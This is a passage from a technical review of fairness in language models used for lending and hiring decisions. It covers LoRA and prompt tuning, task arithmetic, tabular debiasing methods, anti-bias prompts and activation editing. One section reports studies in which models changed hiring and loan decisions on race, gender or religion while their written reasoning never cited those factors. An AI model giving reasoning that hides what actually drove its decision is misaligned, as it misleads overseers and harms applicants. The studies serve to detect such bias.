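IA3 multiplies some of these signals by learned numbers. If a key is (2, −1, 3) and the learned vector is (1, 0.5, 1.2), the new key is (2, −0.5, 3.6). IA3 can strengthen or weaken existing signals, but it cannot mix them into new ones. LoRA can mix them, because the matrix BA that it adds to W can combine inputs in up to r new ways. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning don't change the layers, but the vectors they learn can influence how the model processes every word that follows them.

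Taraghi and colleagues suggest that LoRA and IA3, which they group as adapter methods, leave more of the original model's restraints intact, while learned prompts may bypass them. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the difference, because LoRA usually trains more of them than a learned prompt does. In a model with vectors of length 4,096, a prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 trainable parameters. LoRA with r = 4 has 32,768 for each square matrix of that width, and it usually adapts dozens of matrices.

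The grouping also makes LoRA look better than its own results justify. IA3 caused no significant deterioration on any overall fairness measure, but LoRA significantly lowered ambiguous accuracy. In direct comparisons, IA3 kept ambiguous accuracy higher than every other method did. LoRA was not significantly better than either kind of learned prompt on any overall fairness measure.

A follow-up with different settings makes the ranking even less certain. It used supervised fine-tuning with five passes through one conversation data set. The table shows average changes from the original models, with accuracy in percentage points.

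| Method | Ambiguous accuracy | Disambiguated accuracy | Ambiguous bias | Disambiguated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA3, scaling queries | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| IA3, scaling keys | −8.5 | −1.2 | +0.016 | +0.003 |
| LoRA, r = 4 | −5.9 | +0.2 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| LoRA, r = 8 | −7.4 | −7.3 | −0.017 | +0.024 |
| LoRA, r = 16 | −6.0 | −8.1 | −0.018 | +0.026 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 20 vectors | −9.4 | −12.5 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
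| Prompt-Tuning, 100 vectors | −32.8 | −24.3 | −0.061 | +0.003 |
| P-Tuning, 20 vectors | −21.6 | −9.6 | −0.002 | +0.021 |
| P-Tuning, 100 vectors | −22.3 | −18.1 | −0.030 | +0.032 |

The first IA3 setting, which the main study used, had an average effect of zero on all four measures here, most likely because IA3 hardly changed the models' answers to these questions. If so, the result would not reassure a bank that has to train a model until it can assess loans. When the researchers scaled keys instead of queries, ambiguous accuracy fell by 8.5 points. They report this difference as not significant (p = 0.125), but that is the smallest p-value their test can produce with only four base models, and it occurs only when all four differ in the same direction.

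LoRA's results also depend on its rank. The main study used r = 4, which did not reduce disambiguated accuracy, but r = 8 lowered it by 7.3 points. Learned prompts still did worse than LoRA on average, though by less than the main comparison suggests. With 100-vector Prompt-Tuning, the models lost correct answers on a third of the ambiguous questions while their bias score improved, so the bias score can be misleading on its own.

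### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Taraghi and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning. Two studies from 2024 compared it with LoRA and seem to disagree.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, and two image models on photographs of faces. They measured each group's accuracy, SPD and the equalised odds difference (which they abbreviate EOD, though it is closer to AOD). They found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance and was not consistently less fair. In one image model, LoRA did worse for some racial groups, but this disadvantage disappeared with a stronger base model. LoRA's rank made little difference.

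They also trained the language models on 50,000 restaurant and shop reviews that gave no clue to the writer's gender, then had the models guess the gender. The fine-tuned models tended to be less biased than the originals, regardless of method. In a translation test from Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender, the content of the data mattered more. Models trained on balanced examples used "he" and "she" about equally often, while those trained on stereotyped examples strongly reproduced the stereotype.

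One of their measurements failed because the models had acquired a preference for a word, regardless of the question. When asked yes-or-no questions about the reviews, the fully fine-tuned Llama answered "yes" more than 99% of the time and the LoRA version answered "no" 99% of the time, even when the researchers reversed the meaning of the question. This could have been mistaken for a huge difference in gender bias. Multiple-choice tests such as BBQ could have the same problem if fine-tuning gives a model a preference for one option letter.

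In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models specifically to remove harmful stereotypes. They collected toxic or stereotyped completions of phrases such as "she should work as a", had another model write harmless replacements, and trained Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B on the replacements. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions, but low-rank LoRA left most of them in place. The lower the rank, the closer the models' word probabilities stayed to those of the original models. However, the model that wrote the replacements also judged the results, which may have favoured whichever version imitated it best.

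Their second experiment is weaker evidence about fairness. They shrank one group in the training data, trained classifiers for film reviews and short statements, and measured the accuracy gap between the larger and smaller groups. They do not describe these groups as demographic. For GPT-2 on film reviews, with the smaller group making up a quarter of the data, the gap was 7.8 points at rank 2, 3.4 at rank 64 and 2.0 after full fine-tuning. For the larger OPT 1.3B, rank hardly affected the gap. Some of the OPT figures are identical for two different group balances, which looks like a copying error.

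The two studies are compatible if low-rank LoRA mainly keeps a model close to its original state. This is harmless or even useful when the original model is fairly unbiased and the new task is unrelated to stereotypes, as in most of Ding's tests, but it is a drawback when the fine-tuning data is meant to correct the model. A bank that relies on a developer's earlier debiasing might therefore prefer a low rank, while one that relies on an edited training set, as with correlation tuning, should check whether a low rank lets the model learn the correction. Neither study compared these two cases.

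### Adding and scaling task vectors

Another way to adapt a model is to do arithmetic on its parameters. Let θ₀ be the list of all the original parameters and θ₁ the list after full fine-tuning on some task. The task vector is the difference, Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, and an engineer can add any multiple of it to the original:

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λΔ

With λ = 0 the model is unchanged, with λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned model, and with λ = 0.5 every parameter is halfway to its fine-tuned value. Engineers can also add together vectors from several tasks without further training.

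Adding a task vector can change the gap between groups because a vector made from one group's data changes different parameters from a vector made from another's. For example, a single parameter might set how strongly the word "wife" counts as a sign of hate speech, although real parameters rarely have such a clear meaning. If this parameter is 0.5 in the original model and 0.1 after training on posts about women, its entry in the task vector is −0.4. Adding half the vector lowers the parameter to 0.3, so the model wrongly flags fewer posts about women. The rest of the vector changes parameters that also affect posts about men, which can improve or worsen the model's results on those posts.

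In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) divided posts from a hate speech dataset by the group each one concerned and fully fine-tuned a separate Llama 2 7B model on each part. They then added all the resulting task vectors to the original model, scaled by one shared coefficient, λ. Accuracy peaked at around λ = 0.2, where the gaps between gender groups were comparatively wide. Above 0.3, accuracy stayed close to that of full fine-tuning and LoRA, while the statistical parity difference and the equalised odds difference kept shrinking. They saw similar reductions with two smaller language models on a second dataset of comments.

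Results varied considerably across groups, which the averages don't show. When λ was chosen for the best training accuracy, the merged model was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of the seven gender groups but only three of the eight racial groups.

They then added the vector of one poorly served group to a fully fine-tuned model. Adding the vector for men or the one for Asian people steadily narrowed the average gaps as λ rose. Adding the vector for women raised accuracy on posts about trans women but tended to widen the gaps for men. Adding the vector for Native Americans widened the average gaps and left accuracy stable. Only 153 posts in the data were about Native Americans, compared with 2,057 about women, so the vector for Native Americans may largely reflect chance features of a few posts.

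The paper also derives a limit on how large the gap can become. Let λ_g be the multiple for group g, ‖Δ_g‖ the length of its task vector, and L a limit on how fast the model's scores can change as its parameters move. Then

SPD ≤ 2L × Σ |λ_g − 1| × ‖Δ_g‖

The limit implies that changing a group's weight can disturb parity more if the group's task vector is longer. But its derivation assumes that a model with equal weights has no gap at all, and whether that is true is much of what an engineer would want to know. The derivation also requires the weights to add up to the number of groups. Equal weights must therefore all be 1, so the limit cannot explain what happened when the researchers varied a single shared λ from 0 to 1. It fits the experiments with unequal weights better, but only as a rough guide.

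The bank can easily adjust λ after training, but it needs group labels to build the vectors and to choose λ. A value that suits one set of groups can be wrong for another, as the gender and race results show.

### Beyond small models and general chat

The models in Taraghi and colleagues' study have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers limit their strongest conclusions to fine-tuning on conversation. BBQ also differs from a lending decision, because its most sensitive measure is whether the model declines to answer when it has too little information, which a model that must approve or refuse a loan can't do. A fall in accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions is a reason to test the bank's EOD again, but it doesn't predict whether EOD will rise or fall.

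A model can also score well on BBQ because it was trained on BBQ questions. *I CAN Debias* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on these questions raised accuracy on the benchmark to nearly 100%, while performance on general tests fell to about 30%. A bank should therefore ask whether a vendor trained its model on the benchmark it cites.

An organisation's own data is rarely as neutral as general chat. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training on data that leans towards one group. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures from 0% to 100% of one group's view. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. This was still true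 when the researchers counted the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the most likely one. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

They then tried to remove the lean from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data restored an even split in every version, while DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started. This agrees with the finding that DPO disturbed BBQ scores less, and suggests that the reason may be that DPO preserves a model's existing leanings, good or bad. Smaller models trained on the first models' outputs also acquired the leanings, even when those outputs included no opinion questions. The experiments measured political and religious opinions rather than decisions about people, so the size of the effect in lending is unknown.

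The little evidence on larger models gives no reason to think that size solves the problem. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters had the highest accuracy and some of the worst fairness results. Women fared especially badly, and the data contained more than four times as many men as women. Domain tuning can also produce good results. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B kept its prediction in nearly 96% of cases when auditors added demographic or social details. Qwen2.5-7B was also the most resilient model on BBQ, so the choice of base model may partly explain this result.

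The effect of the fine-tuning domain also depends on the base model for qualities other than fairness, such as truthfulness. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) measured truthfulness after LoRA fine-tuning. Gemma 2 2B lost 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on health care or finance but at most 1.6 after training on law, while Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly after training on law or finance.

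Even the spelling and grammar of the training text can affect a fine-tuned model's bias. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on clean text and the other on text with mistakes typical of language learners. When the test questions had many such mistakes, the version trained on them was significantly less biased than the other two models on BBQ and on a test of occupational gender stereotypes. On clean BBQ questions, it was significantly more biased than the version trained on clean text. A bank whose applicants write in a second language could therefore choose the wrong model if it tested only on well-edited applications.

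## Tests of tabular bias-mitigation methods on language models

Software engineers developed most of their fairness methods for tabular data, such as a bank's records, which usually have a row for each customer and a column for each fact. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these methods carry over to language models.

The researchers used three public data sets. Adult holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS holds the records of 6,172 criminal defendants and is used to predict who will reoffend. Credit covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005 and is used to predict who will default. The favourable predictions are a high income, no reoffending and no default. The researchers measured gaps by sex and race in Adult and COMPAS, and by sex and age in Credit, which makes six tasks.

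On each task, the study tested eight established methods on four conventional models (logistic regression, random forest, support vector machine and a small neural network) and eight prompt-based methods on GPT-4o-mini. It repeated this three times, each with a random 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

### How the tabular methods work

Correlation tuning changes the recorded group of some people in the training data and leaves everything else about them alone. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, measure the link between group and outcome with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link. Let n₁₁ be the number of people in the privileged group with a favourable outcome and n₁₀ the number with an unfavourable one, and let n₀₁ and n₀₀ be the same counts for the other group. Then

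φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the two group sizes and the two outcome totals)

The method picks k people at random from the privileged group's favourable cases and records them as members of the other group. Phi reaches 0 when

k = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / (n₁₀ + n₀₀)

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women repaid their loans. Phi is 0.2 and k is 20, so the method changes the recorded sex of 20 men who repaid. Now 40 of 80 recorded men and 60 of 120 recorded women repaid, so recorded sex no longer predicts repayment. Another version of the method searches for the k that scores best on accuracy and fairness combined. The search can compensate for columns that act as proxies for sex, but it also fits the edit to the model used in the search. On six conventional models, this version cut SPD by 46.9%, AOD by 58.1% and EOD by 51.0% on average.

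LTDD (linear-regression-based training data debugging) edits the columns other than the protected attribute. It fits a straight line that predicts each column from the protected attribute, and subtracts the prediction where the link is strong. If men in the data work 42 hours a week on average and women 36, then a man who works 45 hours and a woman who works 39 both get a value of 3.

*FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) leaves the classifier's training data unchanged and trains a second model to predict each person's protected attribute from the other columns. When a new case arrives, the classifier receives this prediction instead of the true value. It may therefore receive "male" for a woman who works long hours. Changing a person's recorded sex can't change the decision, so the flip rate is zero by design. For a random forest on Adult, FairMask reduced the EOD between the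 sexes from 0.24 to 0.06 without lowering accuracy.

MAAT and MirrorFair each combine two models. MAAT trains one for accuracy and one for fairness and merges their predictions. MirrorFair flips everyone's protected attribute in a copy of the training data, trains a second model on the copy, and combines the two models so that their biases partly cancel. Xiao and colleagues point out that MirrorFair is hard to use with a model that gives no probabilities, such as a bank's language model that only answers yes or no. The other three methods were adversarial debiasing, reject-option classification and a correction that equalises error rates by changing some of the outputs.

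A language model receives each row as text, so editing one value can make the whole record implausible. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, wrote Adult records as statements such as "relationship is Husband, and sex is Male", and Li and colleagues followed the same format. If correlation tuning changes only "Male" to "Female", the record describes a female husband. Similarly, a 3-hour working week may be a reasonable input for a logistic regression, but a language model has learned from pre-training what working hours are typical. Neither study tested whether such oddities weaken the methods.

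### Prompted models compared with conventional ones

Averaged over the six tasks, the conventional methods had 48.3% lower SPD, 59.6% lower EOD and 51.6% lower AOD than the prompt-based ones. The conventional models were also 11.1% more accurate. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons (three metrics on six tasks) and significantly better at prediction in 20 of 24.

A single task, COMPAS by race, accounts for much of the fairness difference. On that task, GPT-4o-mini's SPD averaged 0.389 after mitigation, compared with 0.116 for the conventional models. Without it, the three differences shrink to about 31%, 35% and 29%.

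GPT-4o-mini also started from a worse position, with an average SPD of 0.237 before mitigation, compared with 0.154 for the conventional models. The conventional methods halved the conventional models' average SPD to 0.076, while the prompt-based methods cut GPT-4o-mini's by 38%, to 0.148. The prompt-based methods were therefore less effective on average, but much of the final difference existed before mitigation.

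Li and colleagues repeated the prompting tests on Adult with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional models did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons of fairness and predictive performance. After mitigation, the four stronger models had an average SPD between the sexes of 0.210, worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.154. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini (83% against 77%) and had the same SPD, but its EOD was 0.316 against 0.179. DeepSeek was a partial exception, with an average EOD between the sexes of 0.083, slightly below the conventional models' 0.093. The study did not fine-tune any of the four models, and newer models have since overtaken them, so its results are weak evidence of how a strong model trained on the bank's own records would perform.

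The data sets are old and widely available, so the language models may have seen them in pre-training. Li and colleagues argue that this would favour the language models if anything. That is reasonable for accuracy but doubtful for fairness. High incomes in Adult are much more common among men, so a model that had memorised every answer would reproduce that difference and have a large SPD.

### Choosing the examples in a prompt

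The prompt-based methods select or alter the 16 solved cases that come before the question. One method picks them at random, and another changes some of their outcomes to weaken the link with the protected attribute. Three more use equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome, only the disadvantaged group with mixed outcomes, or only the disadvantaged group with favourable outcomes. The last three impose the same conditions but choose the examples with a search procedure called FCG (fairness via clustering-genetic).

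The same choice of examples could work much better for one attribute than for another. On COMPAS, examples balanced by group and outcome reduced SPD from 0.236 to 0.015 between the sexes, but only from 0.608 to 0.551 between racial groups. On Credit, GPT-4o-mini had an SPD of just 0.018 between age groups without examples, and six of the eight methods raised it, two of them to 0.104.

Hu and colleagues, who devised FCG, had reported much better results. Their procedure divides the training data into four parts by group and outcome and uses clustering to pick 40 varied records from each. It then draws small sets of examples, prompts the model with them, and scores the answers for predictive performance and fairness. Records from high-scoring sets become more likely to appear in the next draw. After ten rounds, the highest-scoring records become the final examples. With eight examples of women,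 half of them high earners, GPT-3.5-turbo's SPD on Adult fell from 0.223 without examples to 0.066, and its accuracy rose from 69% to 78%.

The scoring step uses only 60 validation records, balanced by group and outcome, which leaves about 15 in each combination. One changed answer therefore moves a true-positive rate by almost 7 percentage points, so a record may get a high score by chance.

To find out why examples of women helped, Hu and colleagues changed only the word for sex in each example. Changing women to men raised GPT-3.5-turbo's SPD from 0.145 to 0.227, which suggests that the word itself mattered, not just the incomes and jobs in the examples. But the effect of using examples of women varied by model, even within their study. With four examples, all women, SPD on Adult fell from 0.231 to 0.156 for Claude 3 Haiku and rose from 0.063 to 0.145 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

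Other work reports more encouraging results for this approach. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) introduces four methods and reports that they reduce gaps in approval rates on widely used data sets. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) reports that examples selected with one model also work in larger models, which would be the kind of transfer that Hu's Claude results lack. Li and colleagues did not include either approach in their comparison.

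Reversing the outcomes in the examples can sharply reduce EOD, but it can also lower accuracy. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) gave 50 examples from Adult to GPT-3.5. EOD between the sexes was 0.483 without examples, 0.271 with them, and 0.037 with their outcomes reversed. Reversing the outcomes also cut accuracy from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men.

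### Balanced and natural test sets

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier prompt-based studies looked successful partly because of their test sets. Hu's test set, for example, had 512 records, with equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners. Li and colleagues therefore tested the same prompt-based methods on balanced sets of 512 Adult records and on random samples of the same size. The table shows averages over the eight methods.

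| Metric | Balanced test set | Natural test set |
|---|---|---|
| SPD, sex | 0.065 | 0.150 |
| SPD, race | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| EOD, sex | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| EOD, race | 0.076 | 0.162 |

SPD more than doubled on the natural sets, as expected, because it depends on base rates. A model with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in both groups has an SPD of 0 on a balanced set, but 0.12 if 30% of the men and 13% of the women are high earners. A bank can therefore infer little about its real applicants' approval rates from a low SPD on a balanced test set.

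The EOD results need a different explanation, because EOD only compares people who are actually high earners and shouldn't depend on how many there are. EOD hardly changed for sex but doubled for race. Chance may explain much of this. A random sample of 512 Adult records contains about a dozen non-white high earners, compared with 128 in a balanced set. A true-positive rate based on a dozen people can easily be off by 15 points, and because EOD ignores the direction of a gap, random errors tend to make it larger. A bank needs a sample with natural proportions to measure SPD, but for EOD, having plenty of qualified people in each group is more important.

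Balanced testing also can't fully explain the gap between Hu's results and Li's. When Li and colleagues used FCG to select examples of women with mixed incomes, GPT-4o-mini's SPD on the balanced sets was 0.159, slightly worse than 0.143 without examples. Under nearly the same conditions, Hu and colleagues saw GPT-3.5-turbo's SPD fall by 70%. The two studies used different models and different numbers of examples, but FCG seems not to have transferred even on a favourable test set.

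Li and colleagues list the study by Liu and colleagues among those that used balanced tests, but this looks wrong, at least for Adult. The share of high earners in each group can be calculated from the group's accuracy, approval rate and true-positive rate. The published figures give about 13% for women and 30% for men in Liu's test set. Liu and colleagues concluded that prompted GPT-3.5 was less fair than conventional models on Adult and COMPAS, which agrees with Li's main finding.

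### Fine-tuning on corrected data

A prompt with 16 examples uses very little of a bank's data, while a conventional model learns from all of it. To make the comparison more equal, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training sets, first without mitigation and then with correlation tuning, LTDD or FairMask. They did not include MAAT or MirrorFair in this test, so how either performs on a fine-tuned language model is still unknown.

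Fine-tuning was much better than prompting. Without mitigation, GPT-4o-mini reached 87% accuracy on Adult, compared with 85% for the conventional models, and its fairness gaps were slightly smaller. Correcting the data before fine-tuning reduced SPD, EOD and AOD by a further 39% to 45% on average, depending on the model and metric. Each combination of task and method cost about $8 and took about an hour.

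The fine-tuned models had smaller average gaps than the much cheaper conventional methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, but none of the differences was significant. The comparisons put the corrected data at a slight disadvantage, because Li and colleagues averaged the models trained on it together with those trained on the original records, so the test doesn't show that the corrections failed.

How well a correction worked depended on both the model and the task. The table shows SPD before and after correlation tuning.

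| Task | Conventional models | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.098 → 0.055 | 0.093 → 0.093 | 0.122 → 0.104 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.284 → 0.060 | 0.224 → 0.043 | 0.134 → 0.085 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.287 → 0.080 | 0.432 → 0.117 | 0.229 → 0.206 |
| Credit, sex | 0.021 → 0.009 | 0.013 → 0.008 | 0.016 → 0.006 |
| Credit, age | 0.053 → 0.026 | 0.057 → 0.053 | 0.022 → 0.051 |

Correlation tuning cut the racial gap on COMPAS by just over 70% in both the conventional models and GPT-4o-mini, but by only 10% in Qwen. On Adult, it had no effect on GPT-4o-mini's racial gap and little effect on its gap by sex, where SPD fell from 0.168 to 0.161, compared with a fall from 0.181 to 0.133 in the conventional models.

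One possible reason is that correlation tuning works only on a model that relies on the recorded attribute. COMPAS records are short, so the word for race may strongly influence the prediction. An Adult record that mentions a husband or wife reveals the person's sex anyway, and GPT-4o-mini may be better than a small model at picking up such clues. This would not explain why Qwen responded so differently on COMPAS.

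FairMask showed the opposite pattern on Adult. It barely changed the SPD between racial groups in the conventional models (0.098 to 0.092) but lowered it from 0.093 to 0.052 in GPT-4o-mini. However, Peng and colleagues designed FairMask to change only the cases the model classifies, while Li and colleagues describe applying it to the training data before fine-tuning. The language-model results may therefore reflect a different method from the one Peng and colleagues designed.

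Liu and colleagues had found similar inconsistency with a simpler correction, changing the number of records from each group in the training data. On COMPAS, repeating records from the smaller racial group lowered a random forest's SPD from 0.271 to 0.250 but raised fine-tuned GPT-3.5's from 0.193 to 0.212. Removing records from the larger group lowered GPT-3.5's SPD to 0.150 and left the forest's almost unchanged. GPT-3.5's figures varied by about 0.03 between runs, so only its drop to 0.150 is larger than that variation.

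Li's fine-tuning results have a related weakness. The researchers fine-tuned on one fixed split of the data and ran each test three times on the same people. The repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the result would change with different training records. A COMPAS test set has only about 1,230 people, which gives SPD a margin of error of roughly 0.06. The large reductions on COMPAS are well outside that margin, but Qwen's drop from 0.229 to 0.206 is within it.

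### Models that approve almost nobody

LTDD produced some of the lowest gaps in the study. On Adult by sex, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's SPD from 0.168 to 0.017. But the model's F1 score, averaged over both outcomes, fell from 0.814 to 0.568. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. Accuracy fell less, from 87% to 79%, because about three-quarters of the people in Adult are low earners and a model can be right about most people by predicting low income for everyone.

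Based on the reported scores, the model predicted a high income for about 20% of people before LTDD and identified 64% of the high earners. Afterwards, those figures fell to about 4% and 15%. A model that never predicts a high income has an SPD, EOD and AOD of exactly 0, and this model had moved most of the way towards that. If it predicted a high income for 4.6% of men and 2.9% of women, for example, SPD would be only 0.017, but men would still receive that prediction 1.6 times as often. EOD rose slightly, from 0.055 to 0.069, even though the model correctly identified far fewer high earners.

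A model that approves nearly everyone also looks fair, because its approval rates differ little between groups. After LTDD, Qwen had an SPD of 0.004 between age groups on Credit, but it identified only about 1% of the customers who later defaulted. Some of the average improvement from corrected data therefore comes from models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

This also casts doubt on the one clear case in which correlation tuning made SPD worse. Before the edit, Qwen approved about 94% of Credit customers and caught 20% of the defaulters, which left little room for a gap between age groups. After the edit, it approved 91% and caught 29%, and its SPD of 0.051 was close to that of GPT-4o-mini and the conventional models without mitigation. The edit may have improved Qwen's predictions of credit risk and so revealed a gap that its higher approval rate had hidden. A bank that compared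 only SPD would have kept the unedited model, which approves more customers who default.

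## Experiments with prompts and internal activations across settings

Correcting the training data only helps a bank that is about to train a model. A bank already using a language model can instead add an instruction not to discriminate or edit the model's internal activations while it runs, both of which are cheaper. Two studies from 2025 tested these interventions on decisions about applicants. Both found that instructions are unreliable, but they reached different conclusions about whether an edit developed in one setting still works in another.

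### Anti-bias prompts

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model short scenarios, such as a hiring or credit decision, and varied the person's race and gender. Measured discrimination nearly disappeared when they added a sentence stressing that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision. This early result made instructions look sufficient, but the models of 2023 are long out of date, and each scenario was only about a paragraph long.

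Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reproduced the finding and then made the task more realistic. They had models screen 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changing only the name and pronouns to signal whether the candidate was Black or white and female or male. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, Tamkin's stronger warning, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement of equal-opportunity principles. With nothing else added to the prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models they tested.

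They then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even though the anti-bias instructions were still in the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gaps, averaged over the four instructions, reached 12 points.

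Prompt details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models for brief reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference, and a description of Palantir, another technology company, produced gaps in the same direction. Two audits, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) and *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), also found that recent models tend to favour women or marginalised groups in hiring when they show a preference.

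Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that instructions could fail even without realistic context. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on fictional applicants. The profiles listed grade average, number of student clubs and number of recommendation letters for university applicants, and years of experience, degree and referrals for job applicants. The only sign of race was a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or white Americans.

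Their bias score measures how much decisions about the same profile vary when it is given names from the four groups. They code each decision as 1 or 0, take the standard deviation of the four decisions for each profile, average this over all profiles and multiply by 100. A profile with four identical decisions scores 0, a three-to-one split scores 43.3 and an even split scores 50. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, so changing the name changed the decision for 27% to 31% of profiles.

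Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score to 19.60, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.07. Other instructions brought the score close to 0, but only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. LLaMA mostly accepted nearly everyone. As with LTDD on tabular data, a bank that looked only at the fairness score would have chosen a useless model.

Later work has not found a more reliable instruction. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested asking models for their reasoning and adding a statement supporting diversity. Neither consistently reduced gender bias, and asking for reasoning made the models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested models on anonymised résumés from Singapore, brief explanations slightly increased the average disparity between groups.

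### Written reasoning that omits race and gender

A bank may not be able to catch discrimination by reading a model's reasoning. In conditions where the decisions were clearly biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning mode, changed its decision when the candidate's demographic signals changed. The reasoning never acknowledged those signals.

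One of these résumés described a military IT specialist with an engineering degree. The model gave the candidate an interview under the name Tamika Williams, describing the core skills as transferable, but rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Both responses raised the same concerns about the military background, the résumé's format and the older technology, and neither would have looked suspicious on its own.

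Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closest to replicating this finding. They had seven models reason about the same collection of résumés. Another model suggested attributes that might affect the decision and wrote versions of each application with the attribute strengthened or removed. The researchers then tested whether the decisions changed and whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a factor. The decisions again favoured women and candidates with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, and the reasoning mostly did not cite gender or race as a factor. These effects are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, and Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of reasoning and to their own strict statistical tests.

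However, some models do mention demographics. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded many demographic effects from their list because the relevant attribute appeared in the reasoning for more than 30% of the changed decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Some edits were more explicit than a name change, such as adding the phrase "male Director", which may have made the attribute more likely to be mentioned.

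The researchers ran the same test on loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical applicants, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it called a debt-to-income ratio insurmountable for one applicant but decided that good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. A bank therefore needs a counterfactual test even if it reads every explanation.

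### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's alternative to prompting was affine concept editing, which changes the vectors inside the model. They computed a direction for race and another for gender, separately for each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on texts about people from each of two groups, and average its activation vectors over all the words. Call the two averages r₁ and r₀.
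2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by σ, the standard deviation of the activations in that coordinate. They call this whitening. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction: b = ½ (r₁·u + r₀·u).
4. Whenever the model runs, shift each activation vector v so that it lies at the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

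Here v·u is the projection of v onto u, meaning how far v extends along u. Suppose the average projections are 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so b is 3. The edit changes a projection of 4.5 or 1.7 to 3. It doesn't change the part of the vector at right angles to u.

The simpler projection method that Chand and colleagues used would move both vectors to 0, a value unusual for either group. Karvonen and Marks found that moving the projection to 0 worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

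Whitening gives more weight to coordinates that separate the groups reliably. Suppose the group averages differ by 2 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 4, and by 1 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviations changes these differences to 0.5 and 2, so u points mostly along the second coordinate. Because u no longer points straight from one group's average to the other's, the edit removes only part of the difference, and the distance between the averages shrinks from 2.24 to 1.70.

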